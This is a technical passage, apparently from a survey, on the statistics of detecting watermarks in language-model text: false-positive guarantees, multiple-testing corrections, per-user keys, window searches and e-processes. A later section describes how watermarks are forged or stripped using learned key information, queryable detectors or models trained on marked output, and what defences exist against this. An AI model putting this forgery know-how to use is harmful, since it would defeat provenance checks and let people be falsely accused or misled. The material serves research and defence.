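The detector can use whichever s gives the smallest bound, since the true probability lies below all of them. In the example with 20 heavy and 80 light tokens, a score of 52 has a true p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and this inequality gives about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The Gamma approximation gives 1 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low. A good conservative formula has to stay above the true value but be tighter than the inequality.

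Mistral checked the method's guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. This rules out derivation errors like those an approximate tail probability can introduce. Like other per-text guarantees, though, these don't limit the false-positive rate of the one key in use.

TextOrca detected watermarks well in Mistral's tests despite the conservative formula. At a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 91–95% of 256-token responses marked with Keyrings, Mistral's own form of Gumbel-max. It also detected more TextSeal responses than TextSeal's official weighted detector did on the same texts. TextOrca can score another company's watermark, given the key, because the null distribution depends on the keyed values and the weights, not on the method that generated the marked text.

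### Passages that a person and a model would write identically

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which a person and a model would both complete the same way after the first few words. A detector with a 1% per-text guarantee can recognise the model's version of such a text at most about 1% of the time, according to the limit that He, Liu and their co-authors derived. Formulas, standard contract clauses and well-known quotations present the same problem.

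If a detector wrongly flags one of these passages under a given key, it will do so every time someone submits the passage on its own. Suppose 1,000 licence notices, oaths and legal clauses were in circulation before an operator randomly chose the key. At a 1% threshold, the detector will flag about ten of them on average. At a threshold of 1 in 100,000, there is only about a 1% chance that it flags any of them. An operator can also score well-known passages in advance and exempt those that are flagged, which can only reduce false alarms.

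When an otherwise unmarked essay contains a familiar passage, the false-positive formula still applies to the whole essay. In a marked essay, the passage adds noise and makes detection harder. An entropy-weighted detector can reduce this loss if its helper model can predict most of the passage's words, because the detector gives predictable words little weight. The guarantee doesn't cover a person who copies a quotation from watermarked text, because those words already depend on the key.

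### Waiting for enough entropy

To hide the watermark, the main scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir doesn't begin marking a text until its opening contains λ bits of entropy. If marking began at the first word, the random number for that word would depend only on the key, so the same prompt would always produce the same first word. Anyone could notice this by repeating the prompt several times.

If an opening has λ bits of entropy, the model had a probability of at most 2^(−λ) of writing it, so two answers almost never share an opening or the random numbers derived from it.

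This rule can also leave predictable text without any watermark, since a model that recites a famous speech may never accumulate λ bits. At λ = 128, marking would start after about 128 tokens if every choice were 50/50, about 270 tokens for 90/10 choices and about 1,600 for 99/1 choices. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* points out that the scheme can handle even very low entropy per token if a large enough block of the text stays unchanged.

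## Testing many keys, passages and documents

A false-positive guarantee covers one test of one text with one key, but a working detector often runs many tests. Suppose it compares a text with N independent keys and flags the text if any key gives a p-value of p or less. Unmarked text passes a single test with probability 1 − p and all N tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the detector flags it with probability

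1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With a million keys and a threshold of one in a million for each, the detector flags 63% of unmarked texts. To limit the overall error to α, the threshold for each key has to be

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N) ≈ α/N.

For a million keys and an overall error of 0.1%, the allowed error per test is about one in a billion. The simpler rule α/N is called the Bonferroni correction. It holds even if the tests are not independent, because the probability of at least one false positive never exceeds the sum of the tests' separate false-positive probabilities.

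The stricter threshold is 6.00 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3.09, so a marked text has to be about 3.8 times as long to have the same chance of detection. For Gumbel-max text in which every token is a 90/10 choice, the length rises from 170 tokens to about 640. The required length grows much more slowly as further keys are added, and going from a million keys to a billion requires only about 38% more text.

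### One key per user

A provider may want to know which account generated a text. Fernandez and colleagues give each of M users a separate key. The detector tries every key, takes the lowest p-value p, and reports 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ as the p-value for the whole search. To save computation, all users share one list of random numbers at each step, shifted by a different number of places for each user. Each user's score uses different entries from the list, so the scores of an unmarked text remain practically independent.

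One simulation had 1,000 users with 100 marked texts each, averaging 149 tokens, and added users without texts to imitate a larger service. At an overall false-positive rate of one in a million, the share of Gumbel-max texts that the detector traced to the right user fell from 61% with ten users to 46% with 10,000. For green-list texts, it fell from 69% to 55%.

A detector that identifies users can also make a false accusation by flagging a marked text but naming the wrong person. Fernandez and colleagues found no such errors at this scale, as expected. With 10,000 users and an overall false-positive rate of one in a million, a single key must reach a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰. The chance that any of the other 9,999 keys does so is below one in a million, provided the text doesn't borrow from those users' outputs.

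Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, argue that checking every user's key would be too slow for a service like ChatGPT, which reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users at the time. They write each user's number in binary and draw two keys for each digit, one for 0 and one for 1. The model marks the text with the keys that match the digits of the user's number. For 180 million users, 28 digits and 56 keys are enough in the simplest version. Identifying the user requires a text long enough to carry 28 marks, but the provider can still detect a shorter text as its own.

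Testing fewer keys requires a smaller correction for multiple tests, but without a correction, even 56 keys with a 1% threshold each would flag 43% of unmarked texts. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by requiring an underlying watermark whose false-positive rate is so low that it remains negligible when multiplied by 56.

A more elaborate version protects innocent users when several people combine their outputs. It gives users longer codes, chosen so that a mixture of a few people's codes still identifies at least one of them and nobody else. The amount of marked text required grows slightly faster than the square of the number of colluding users.

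### A shared key for detection

Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, tested a detector that takes the best score over all users' keys. It flagged 17.8% of unmarked texts with 20 users and 29.5% with 2,000. Fu and Russell tuned the thresholds on a development set. If they had calculated them from the null distribution with the formula of Fernandez and colleagues, then as the number of users grew, the false-positive rate would have stayed fixed and the detector would have missed more marked texts.

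Their remedy is to split the tokens into two groups, using a hash of the context. The model marks one group with a key that all users share and the other with the user's own key. The detector uses only the shared key to decide whether a text is marked, so it runs a single test however many users there are. In the main experiment, with 1,000 users, this lowered the false-positive rate from 23.1% to 10.9%. A variant that also required a high score under at least one user's key lowered it to 9.2%. The share of texts for which the detector got both the verdict and the user right fell from 75.4% to about 72%, because fewer tokens identified the user.

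If half the tokens carry the shared key, detection needs about twice as much text as it would if they all did. Testing N user keys and correcting for the number of tests can require less or more text than that. At an overall error rate of 0.1%, the two approaches need the same amount of text at about 160 users, under a normal approximation. A service with millions of accounts is therefore better off with a shared key, while a company with a dozen departments could test every key and apply the correction.

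### Several keys for one model

TextSeal uses two keys to vary its answers, and its detector avoids a second test by combining the two scores of each token before adding anything up. If the generator uses the second key for a share r of tokens, the combined score is

(1 − r) · s₁ + r · s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the Gumbel-max scores under the two keys. In unmarked text this has mean 1 and variance (1 − r)² + r², so there is one total with one null distribution. Sander and colleagues report that this works better than calculating two p-values and combining them afterwards.

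r is 10% by default, which makes the variance 0.82. Detection then takes about 22% more text than with a single key. Testing the keys separately and halving the threshold would take about 40% more text at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Mistral's Keyrings watermark instead draws a set of eight keys, called a keyring, for each request. Mistral tried 1, 4, 16 and 64 keyrings. Since a whole answer uses the same keyring, a detector can find it by testing each one separately. With 64 keyrings, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 0.1% requires a p-value of at most about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ in each test, and about 1.8 times as much text as testing a single keyring. Averaging the scores of all 64, as TextSeal does with two, would require 64 times as much text, because 63 of them would contribute only noise. Combining scores is therefore better suited to watermarks that mix a few keys within a text.

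Replacing the key regularly adds tests too. After five years of monthly changes, a provider has 60 keys to check. Without a correction, testing each key at a 1% false-positive rate would flag 45% of unmarked texts. If the provider knows when a text first appeared, it can skip keys introduced later and correct only for the number it tests.

No single provider can correct for someone checking a text with several companies' detectors. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* announces a public verification page and a detection service for software developers. A teacher who runs an essay through five companies' detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm. The teacher can correct for this by requiring a p-value of at most 0.2% from each detector, but only if the detectors return p-values rather than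 just "yes" or "no".

### Searching for where the watermark starts

A detector may also have to find the marked part of a text. Christ, Gunn and Zamir's watermark begins after an unmarked opening of unknown length, so the detector tries every possible length. Kordi Boroujeny, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models*, calculate an exact Gamma p-value for each possibility. If p is the lowest of them, the p-value of the whole search is

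1 − (1 − p)^(L − h),

where L is the length of the text in bits and h is the length of the context. The formula suits this watermark because the opening is part of the input to the pseudorandom function. Each guess at the opening produces new random numbers, so the scores of an unmarked text are independent. A text of 200 tokens with 17 bits each and a context of five tokens has 3,315 possible openings, and an overall error of 0.1% requires a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

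Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues also hide a message in the text, such as the version of the model. The message determines which range of random numbers makes the model write a 1. The detector has to try every message with every opening, and the formula becomes

1 − (1 − |M| · p)^(L − h),

where |M| is the number of possible messages. Different messages shift the same random numbers, so their scores are not independent. Multiplying p by |M| is the Bonferroni correction, which doesn't need independence. With 16 messages, the required p-value falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

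To save time, the detector can try a few widely spaced messages and then search near the best one. The correction must still count all 16 messages, because the search could have ended at any of them.

Detecting the watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues involves far more comparisons, since the detector matches each block of text against every stretch of a secret sequence. For a text of 400 tokens, blocks of 100 and a sequence of 1,000, there are 301 × 901 = 271,201 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would be needlessly strict because neighbouring comparisons share most of their tokens. Rescoring the text under fresh keys avoids this problem if the detector repeats the entire search for each key and compares the best match under the real key with the best match under each fresh key.

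### Finding marked passages in a long document

If someone pastes a watermarked paragraph into a long human-written report, a score for the whole report may miss it. Testing every possible passage would find the paragraph but require a very large correction for multiple testing, because a 12,000-token document has about 72 million possible pairs of start and end points.

TextSeal's detector checks only windows of 50, 100, 200 tokens and so on, each overlapping the next by half. This leaves about 960 windows in a document of that length. The detector then chooses the strongest of three results:

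- the p-value of the whole document
- the p-value of the best window, multiplied by the number of windows
- the p-value of several windows together, multiplied by the number of ways to choose that many windows and by 5, the largest number of passages it considers

It multiplies the chosen result by 3 because it was chosen from three results. A single window in the 12,000-token document therefore needs a p-value of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ for an overall error of 1%.

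Sander and colleagues tested this by inserting 400 marked tokens into unmarked Wikipedia text. The whole-document test's p-value rose above 1% in documents longer than about 4,000 tokens, while the window search's stayed below 0.01% even at 12,000. In documents of 8,000 tokens, the search still worked when they split the marked text into three pieces. With five pieces of about 80 tokens each, the evidence in each piece was too weak to remain significant after the correction.

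Calibrated detectors are poorly suited to such searches. With 10,000 sample texts, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 10,001. Multiplying it by 960 gives 9.6%, so even a perfect match in one window couldn't produce a positive result at the 1% level.

Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, try to find where marked passages begin and end. They slide a window of fixed length along the text and calculate a p-value at each position by rescoring the window under fresh keys. The p-values stay close to 0 in marked passages and are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked ones. They then use a second procedure to look for places where this distribution changes.

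The p-value guarantee applies to each window separately. A human text of 1,000 tokens has 981 windows of 20 tokens, and on average 49 have a p-value below 5%. Because neighbouring windows share 19 tokens, these low values tend to occur in runs, which can look like short marked passages. Any claim about a particular passage therefore depends on the error rate of the second procedure.

Once TextSeal's detector has declared a watermark somewhere in the document, it drops the corrections for its search and highlights every stretch with a high average score. The false-positive guarantee covers only the claim that the document contains marked text, so individual highlighted sentences may be ones that the author wrote unaided.

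### False alarms among a million documents

Rijo reports that OpenAI's target false-positive rate for textGrain is 1%. At that rate, a detector that checks a million unmarked texts would raise 10,000 false alarms on average. The table shows how stricter thresholds reduce this number. The last column gives the length at which a text watermarked with Gumbel-max and made up of 90/10 choices has a roughly even chance of being detected.

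| Threshold per text | Expected false alarms in a million texts | Chance of at least one, if results are independent | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | Practically 100% | 94 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 320 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% | 400 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 640 |

The last row limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of any false alarm. Corrections for different searches multiply, so a detector that tests 64 keyrings and 960 windows in each of a million documents must correct for about 61 billion tests. Limiting the chance of any false alarm to 0.1% then requires a p-value threshold of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for each test. The marked passage would have to be about six times as long as for a single test at 0.1%.

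Some users of a detector can tolerate a few mistakes. A company that removes machine-written pages from its training data loses little if a small share of the discarded pages are human. It can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged texts. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Sort the N p-values from smallest to largest.
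2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most q · k/N, where q is the share of false alarms the company will accept.
3. Flag the k texts with the smallest p-values.

Step 2 works because a threshold t produces at most about N · t false alarms. If it flags k texts, the share of false alarms among them is about N · t/k, and the procedure picks the loosest threshold that keeps this share at or below q. With a million texts and q = 5%, the threshold is 0.4% if the procedure flags 80,000 texts and 0.004% if it flags only 800.

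A text with a p-value of 0.1% would be a positive in the batch of 80,000 but not in the batch of 800, even though the text and key are the same. The larger batch could also include about 4,000 false alarms. This may be acceptable for filtering web pages, but a university that controls only the false discovery rate does not limit each student's chance of being falsely accused to 5%.

### Results under one key are correlated

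The table's third column assumes independent results, as if each document had its own key. But a detector usually checks all documents with one key, so texts that share phrases tend to score high or low together.

Correlation doesn't change the average number of false alarms across keys, but it makes the number for any one key much less predictable. If the results for a million texts were independent, a 1% threshold would almost always produce between 9,700 and 10,300 false alarms. In the earlier example where two texts typically share 20 of their 1,000 pairs, about one key in ten has a false-positive rate above 1.5%, or more than 15,000 false alarms per million texts.

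The Bonferroni correction holds however the tests are correlated, because it only adds up their false-positive probabilities. At a threshold of one in a billion, a randomly drawn key has at most a 0.1% chance of flagging any of a million unmarked texts. This limits the risk of using one fixed key on that collection, provided nobody who knew the key chose the texts. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ is exact only for independent tests, but at such strict thresholds it gives almost the same result as the Bonferroni bound, N · p.

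A detector can also account for correlation by scoring the whole collection under fresh keys. For each fresh key, it records the lowest p-value in the collection. It then flags a text only if its p-value under the real key is lower than nearly all of these minimums. Shared phrases affect the real and fresh keys alike, so the correction is no stricter than the correlation requires. However, an overall error rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 fresh keys, and the detector must score all million texts under each key.

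The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's limit on the share of false alarms is proven for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive correlation. Phrases shared by two texts push their scores in the same direction, which is enough for the proof if the scores jointly follow a bell curve. To cover every possible kind of correlation, the detector must divide q by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N, which is about 14.4 for a million texts. Even then, the limit applies only to an average over keys, so an unlucky key can produce a much higher share of false alarms in a particular batch.

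### Checking a text as it grows

A platform may want to check a chatbot's messages while they are still arriving. Each check is another test, even when the key and the conversation stay the same. If a detector checks unmarked text at 200 tokens and again at 400, with a 1% false-positive rate for each check, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1.7%. It is less than 2% because both checks include the first 200 tokens. If the detector checks after every token, the risk keeps growing as the text gets longer, and the z-score of an endless unmarked text eventually exceeds any fixed threshold.

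*Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* solves this with the betting method described earlier, in which the detector starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by a factor at each token. An e-process is a running value, such as this stake, that is never negative and whose expected value on unmarked text is at most 1 at every stopping time. A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that depends only on the data observed so far, such as "stop at 1,000 tokens" or "stop when the stake falls below 0.1".

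Suppose the detector stops as soon as the stake reaches 1/α, and this happens with probability P. The expected stake is then at least P/α. Since the expected stake is at most 1, P is at most α. The detector can therefore check the stake after every token, however long the text is, and the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most α. This result is known as Ville's inequality.

The detector can learn from earlier tokens how to bet on the next one. One of the paper's methods multiplies the stake by

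1 − λ + λ · (−ln(1 − u)),

where u is the token's Gumbel-max number and λ is the share of the stake that the detector bets. In unmarked text −ln(1 − u) averages 1, so the factor also averages 1 for any λ. With λ = 0.2, a u of 0.9 multiplies the stake by 1.26, and a u of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.94. Before each token, the detector picks the λ between 0 and ½ that would have made the most money on the tokens so far. The bet is fair as long as the detector sets λ before it sees u.

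Each u must also be new. When a scored pair recurs, its u is already known, so a detector that bet on it could win with certainty. The detector must therefore skip repeated pairs, as the fixed-length tests do.

The paper compared its methods with the usual sums on simulated text and on text from the small model OPT-1.3B. The sums had roughly the intended false-positive rates when checked once at a fixed length. When the detector checked after every token, their false-positive rates quickly became far too high, while those of the e-processes stayed within the limit. At a fixed length, some sums, especially Aaronson's, missed fewer marked texts than the e-processes did, because a test whose guarantee covers repeated checks usually misses more.

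At low temperature, however, the paper's recommended method sometimes detected more watermarked text than the best sum did. This method averages two e-processes, one that uses the bets above and one that estimates the whole betting rule from earlier tokens. In long texts with many predictable tokens, the e-processes kept improving as the text grew, while the sums became slightly less sensitive because those tokens added only noise.

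Averaging also corrects for testing many keys. The average of several e-processes is itself an e-process, however strongly they depend on each other. A provider with 64 keyrings can keep a separate stake for each and flag the text when the average reaches 100, for an overall false-positive rate of 1%. If only one keyring matches the text, its stake has to reach about 6,400 to trigger a flag. The same method works when the start of a marked passage is unknown. The detector can start a new stake at each possible position and average the stakes with weights fixed in advance.

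To test many documents, a detector can use stakes instead of p-values in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It finds the largest k for which at least k texts have a stake of N/(k · q) or more, and flags the k texts with the highest stakes. Each false alarm adds 1/k to the share of flagged texts that are false alarms, and 1/k is at most q/N times that text's stake. The expected stakes of all unmarked texts add up to at most N, so the expected share is at most q. The proof doesn't depend on how the stakes are correlated, so this bound holds without the factor of 14.4 even when all documents share a key.

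With a million texts and q = 5%, each flagged text needs a stake of at least 250 if 80,000 texts are flagged, and at least 25,000 if 800 are. These stakes are the reciprocals of the p-value thresholds of 0.4% and 0.004%, but a marked text usually takes more tokens to reach a stake of 250 than a p-value of 0.4%. The detector must also use each text's stake when testing stopped, because the highest stake the text ever reached can have an expected value above 1, and the proof would then fail.

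## Text written with knowledge of the key

All the bounds so far, including the corrections for many tests, assume that nobody used the key to choose the text. The proofs apply to a text fixed before the key is drawn, so they don't cover a writer who has learned something about the key.

Under any useful key, a detector flags a great many texts. Of the roughly 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens, a green-list detector with a threshold of z = 4 flags about 10⁹³⁵ under any one key. The guarantee is only that a writer who knows nothing about the key is unlikely to produce one of them. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help such a writer, because the bound holds for every text they could choose. A writer who has the key can easily produce a flagged text. Suppose two words would do equally well at half the positions in a 400-token text. A writer who picks a green word whenever at least one of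 the two is green will average 250 green tokens instead of 200, which gives z = 5.

A simple bound covers writers who know only a little. If someone has learned b bits about the key, there are 2ᵇ possible versions of what they learned, and so at most 2ᵇ texts that they might end up writing. A random key flags each of these with probability at most α, so the chance of a false positive is at most

2ᵇ · α.

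This bound becomes useless after seven leaked bits for a 1% guarantee and after 40 for a 10⁻¹² guarantee. Beyond that point, a detector is safe only if the leaked information is too hard to exploit.

### How knowledge of the key gets out

Disclosing the key does the most damage, because anyone who has it can mark any text. There are still good reasons to want to publish it. Fairoze and colleagues mention a patient who wants to check a medical summary without sending it to the provider, and a court that shouldn't have to rely on the accused company to test whether the company's model wrote a text. If the generator and detector share one secret, publishing it would help both the patient and the court, but the detector's results would soon be meaningless. The threat model in *SynthID-Image* (2025), which covers Google's image watermark, treats forgery as the creation of a false positive and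 includes attackers who have obtained private keys.

The damage from a detector that anyone can query depends on what it returns. Exact scores do the most damage because they directly expose the green lists. A detector that answers only "yes" or "no" reveals much less. Someone who starts without any marked text will mostly get "no", and the chance of at least one "yes" in q attempts is at most q · α, where α is the false-positive rate. If α is 10⁻¹², a million attempts have at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a "yes". This limit doesn't apply to people who already have marked text, which includes anyone who can use the model.

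The third leak is the marked output itself. Each text reveals very little, but the provider can't stop the leak without closing the service. A pseudorandom function hides the values for contexts that an observer has never seen, but the model's choices still reveal something about those that recur.

### Forged positives

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, showed that an attacker can learn enough from a model's published output to forge its watermark. After spending less than $50 on queries, at January 2024 ChatGPT prices, they could produce any number of natural-looking texts that the detector flagged more than 80% of the time. They had no access to the detector or to unmarked output from the same model. Their main target was a green-list watermark that earlier researchers had thought safe. What they learned also helped them remove the watermark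 from long texts more than 80% of the time, while no earlier method had reached 25%.

A stricter threshold is a poor defence against forgery. The score of a forged text grows with its length, as it does for text the model watermarked, so the forger can pass it by writing more.

*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness in the forgeries. A forger knows the colours only of word sequences that occurred in the collected output, so forged text tends to be green where its wording is common, while the real watermark also works on rare phrases. The provider can test for this pattern. With 3,000 tokens from one source, the test detected over 90% of forgeries and wrongly rejected about 1% of genuine texts. With 500 tokens, it detected only 16% to 62% of forgeries, depending on the watermark and the forging method. The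 test does not work if the key itself has leaked, and forgers may find ways to avoid the pattern.

Forgeries can also be badly written. In *MarkSec* (2026), two green-list detectors that use one token of context flagged every text forged by one method, but only 47% and 64% of the texts, respectively, were also of acceptable quality. A second method failed completely against one of these detectors.

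### Why short contexts leak more

An observer can learn about a scored pair only if it appears often enough, so the leak depends on how frequently contexts recur. Unigram-Watermark has a single green list, and every page of output provides evidence about it. With one token of context there are 50,000 lists, but the one for "of" is used several times a page. With four tokens there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ lists, and most will never be used twice.

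Gloaguen, Jovanović and their co-authors tried to forge watermarks by training a model on 640,000 watermarked texts. This worked for green lists with one or two tokens of context but not reliably with three. The four-token contexts of SynthID-Text and textGrain should therefore leak much less than one-token designs, at least outside stock phrases.

The watermark that Jovanović and colleagues mainly attacked computes hash values from the candidate token and the three tokens before it, but uses only the smallest. A candidate's colour therefore depends on the candidate and at most one other token, so the same combinations recur far more often than they would if all four tokens determined the colour.

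### Dependence without malice

Most text that depends on a key was written without any intent to forge a watermark. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, call the usual soundness requirement "too narrow" because hardly anyone can now avoid contact with model output. They instead define false positives using a hypothetical ledger of every prompt the model has received and every response it has given, and a rule for which texts count as coming from a response. An alarm is false if the rule doesn't attribute the flagged text to anything in the ledger. In this framework, the usual definition of soundness covers only writers who have never interacted with the model.

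No provider's detector uses such a ledger, but the idea helps define what an alarm would have to mean. The strictest rule counts only exact copies of some part of a response, while a looser one also counts close copies. The table applies both rules to some everyday cases.

| Flagged text | Only exact copies count | Close copies count too |
|---|---|---|
| An essay the model returned with corrected grammar | Correct | Correct |
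| An article that quotes a marked paragraph | Correct for the quotation only | Correct for the quotation only |
| A marked answer with one word changed | False for the whole text | Correct |
| A genuine answer shown under an invented prompt | Correct | Correct |
| A person's thorough reworking of a marked text | False | False |
| New text from a model trained on marked output | False | False |

**Edited human writing.** The alarm about the essay is correct under both rules because the model returned all of it, including the sentences it left alone, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model wrote the essay. Li Xiang made this point to 樊 about textGrain, which can't determine how much of a text came from a person. Even light editing makes a flag more likely. Suppose the model freely chose 40 of an essay's 400 tokens, each with a 75% chance of being green, and the rest are the student's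 own. The expected green count rises from 200 to 210, and a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags about 9% of such essays.

If a journalist quotes a chatbot at length, a detector that searches for marked passages may well find the quotation. A positive result is then correct for the quotation but not for the article as a whole, and a reader who sees only "yes" can't tell which one it refers to.

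**Altered text and false prompts.** Watermarks that survive editing also survive edits that change the meaning. Bai (2025), in *Let Watermarks Speak*, warns that someone could change a few words of a harmless answer to make it offensive and then blame the provider. Someone could also leave the answer unchanged and lie about the prompt. In Bai's example, someone presents ChatGPT's instructions for cooking a steak as its reply to a question about what to do after a pet dies. The alarm is correct under both rules because the text is genuine, even though the conversation never took place.

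**Reworked and borrowed wording.** *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) raises a concern about honest users who read marked output and rewrite it substantially to avoid copying. Their text can still be correlated with the key, so ordinary soundness doesn't protect them. The same could happen to people who merely pick up a model's phrases, though the effect of a few phrases is small. If 20 of a text's 400 scored pairs come from marked output and are green 75% of the time, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 3%.

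A model trained on another model's watermarked output can inherit the watermark. Sander and colleagues call TextSeal "radioactive" for this reason and consider it an advantage, because a company can detect whether a competitor has trained on its output. The strength of the inherited signal varies enormously. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) reports p-values for a SynthID-Text signal ranging from 0.38 to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶³ under different conditions.

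Such an alarm is right that the second model was trained on the first model's marked text, but wrong about which model produced the text being tested. Someone who has only ever used the second model could therefore be accused of using the first. The forgers who trained a model on 640,000 marked texts caused this effect deliberately.

### Soundness against someone who has seen marked text

Cryptographers can strengthen soundness by letting the attacker use the model. Lin, Shahabi and Song call a watermark unforgeable if no efficient attacker can produce, except with negligible probability, a text that

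- the detector flags, and
- is far from every response the attacker has received.

The attacker may choose each prompt after reading the earlier responses. They may also query the detector or, if the design has a public detection key, study the key. Each design has to specify what counts as "far", for example by the number of changed bits or the length of the longest copied passage. Reworked essays and the ordinary output of a model trained on the responses are far from every response under most such measures, so an unforgeable watermark would rarely flag them. This would also make it less useful for detecting that someone had trained on the output, except where the new model repeats passages nearly word for word.

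*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) achieves something close to this for the codes of Christ and Gunn. It compares a real code with an imaginary operator who has no key. When someone requests a codeword, the operator returns a fresh random string and records it. When someone submits a string for checking, the operator accepts it only if it is close enough to a recorded one. A real code is "ideal" if no efficient attacker with access to both the encoder and the decoder can tell it apart from this operator. Since the operator accepts only near-copies of codewords it has issued, an efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of getting the real decoder to accept anything else.

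Alrabiah and colleagues prove that such codes exist and can tolerate changes to any fixed fraction of their bits below one quarter, even if an attacker chooses the changes. The proof relies on a stronger version of the assumption that learning parity with noise is hard. It covers only substitutions, but people editing prose also delete and insert words, which shifts everything that follows. The guarantee applies to codewords, so predictable wording in the text uses up part of the tolerance.

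The detector for these codes must still be kept secret. The watermark of Fairoze and colleagues uses signatures that outsiders can check but not forge, but scattered edits destroy the watermark.

Lin and colleagues try to combine the two advantages. They divide the text into blocks, and each block carries a signature for the one before it:

1. The generator computes a special hash of the finished block. Given this hash and another block, anyone can tell whether the two blocks differ in more than a set share of their bits.
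2. It signs the hash and hides the hash and signature in the next block.
3. The detector extracts them, verifies the signature, and checks whether the preceding block is still close to the one that the generator signed.

A long enough text passes only if all its blocks, except possibly the last, are close to consecutive blocks of a real response. In one version, the detector can also reconstruct the original wording, so a reader could see, for example, that someone had replaced "safe" with "fatal". A yes-or-no answer would not show that change.

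This design also requires a lot of entropy, and it tolerates only substitutions, because an inserted word shifts the later text out of alignment with its blocks. The hidden data grows in proportion to block size, so the method suits long texts better than short ones. The public-key version tolerates a smaller share of changes than the secret-key version. The construction is so far theoretical. Song and Shahabi had conjectured only two months earlier that this kind of unforgeability was feasible.

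### Surviving edits and rejecting altered text

Providers want a watermark to survive small edits, but they don't want to be held responsible for sentences that somebody else has changed. Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Two Halves Make a Whole* that one yes-or-no detector can't satisfy both demands. If it had to flag any text up to d edits away from a response and reject any text d or more edits away, it would have to both flag and reject a text exactly d edits away.

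The theorem is rather narrow because it depends on the two requirements overlapping at d. A designer could avoid it by rejecting only texts that are more than d edits away. The practical conflict is harder to avoid, because changing "safe" to "fatal" takes one edit, as does correcting a typing error. A detector that counts edits must treat the two changes alike, so if it still flags the text as watermarked after the correction, it will also flag the reversed advice.

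Fan and colleagues propose a detector that checks for two watermarks. The first survives moderate editing. The second is a signature on the text, hidden in its last part, which breaks if anyone changes even a word. If the detector finds both, the text is as the model wrote it. If it finds only the first, they conclude that the text came from the model but that someone has altered it.

That second conclusion is unsafe in their construction. The durable watermark is the hash of a public constant, and checking it requires no secret, so anyone could write a text that carries it. The lack of a secret also removes the per-text guarantee, because there is no random key to average over and a text that happens to match will match every time. Using a keyed watermark as the durable one would restore the guarantee for independent text, but outsiders could then no longer check that watermark themselves.

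Bai takes a similar approach to altered text. The model hides a hash of the prompt in its response, and later parts of the response contain hashes of earlier parts. If a hash doesn't match the prompt or the earlier text, the detector still finds the watermark but reports the mismatch. This would expose the steak recipe under the question about the pet, if the person checking has the alleged prompt. The end of a response remains unprotected because no later text contains its hash.

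### Restricted detectors and changing keys

Most watermarks in use have no proof of unforgeability, so providers instead try to limit what information leaks, most simply by restricting access to the detector. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, access to the textGrain detector starts with researchers. A restricted detector that returns only "yes" or "no" gives a forger little information, but Jovanović and colleagues didn't need a detector to forge watermarks. Restriction also brings back the problem of the court and the accused company, since a person whose text is flagged can't easily get the result checked independently.

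Changing the key regularly limits how much output anyone can collect under one key, but nobody knows how much is safe. Each old key also adds another test that could produce a false positive. The detector must keep accepting retired keys to recognise older texts, and as long as it does, a forger can use them too. To rule out a forgery under an old key, the provider would need to know when the text first appeared.

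Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, have the provider pick one of several keys at random for each response and accept a text as genuine only if the detector finds exactly one key's watermark. A forger who learns from a mixture of responses tends to imitate several keys at once, so the provider rejects the forged text. With four keys, the success rate for forged harmful text fell from as much as 87% to as little as 1%.

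The proven protection is much weaker. If a forged text triggers each key independently with probability p, it triggers exactly one with probability

r · p · (1 − p)^(r − 1).

This is largest at p = 1/r, where it is 42% for four keys, and that maximum stays above about 37% however many keys there are. The bound holds only if the forger can't sort the responses by key and the results for different keys are independent. Aremu and colleagues say that it isn't cryptographic unforgeability.

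The rule also wrongly classifies some genuine text as forged. Someone who pastes two genuine answers into one report will often have text marked with two different keys. If both passages are long enough to detect, the provider will declare the report a forgery, although its own model wrote both.

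## What deployed detectors promise and what a positive result shows

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral have described watermarks for their own models' text, but they vary widely in how much they disclose about their detectors' error rates.

| Company | Watermark | Stated false-positive rate | Access to the detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | 1% in published experiments | Public code for use with one's own key; the detector for Gemini's text is unpublished | In the public design, yes, no or "uncertain" |
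| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | None | Eligible organisations, on request | Whether it finds a mark |
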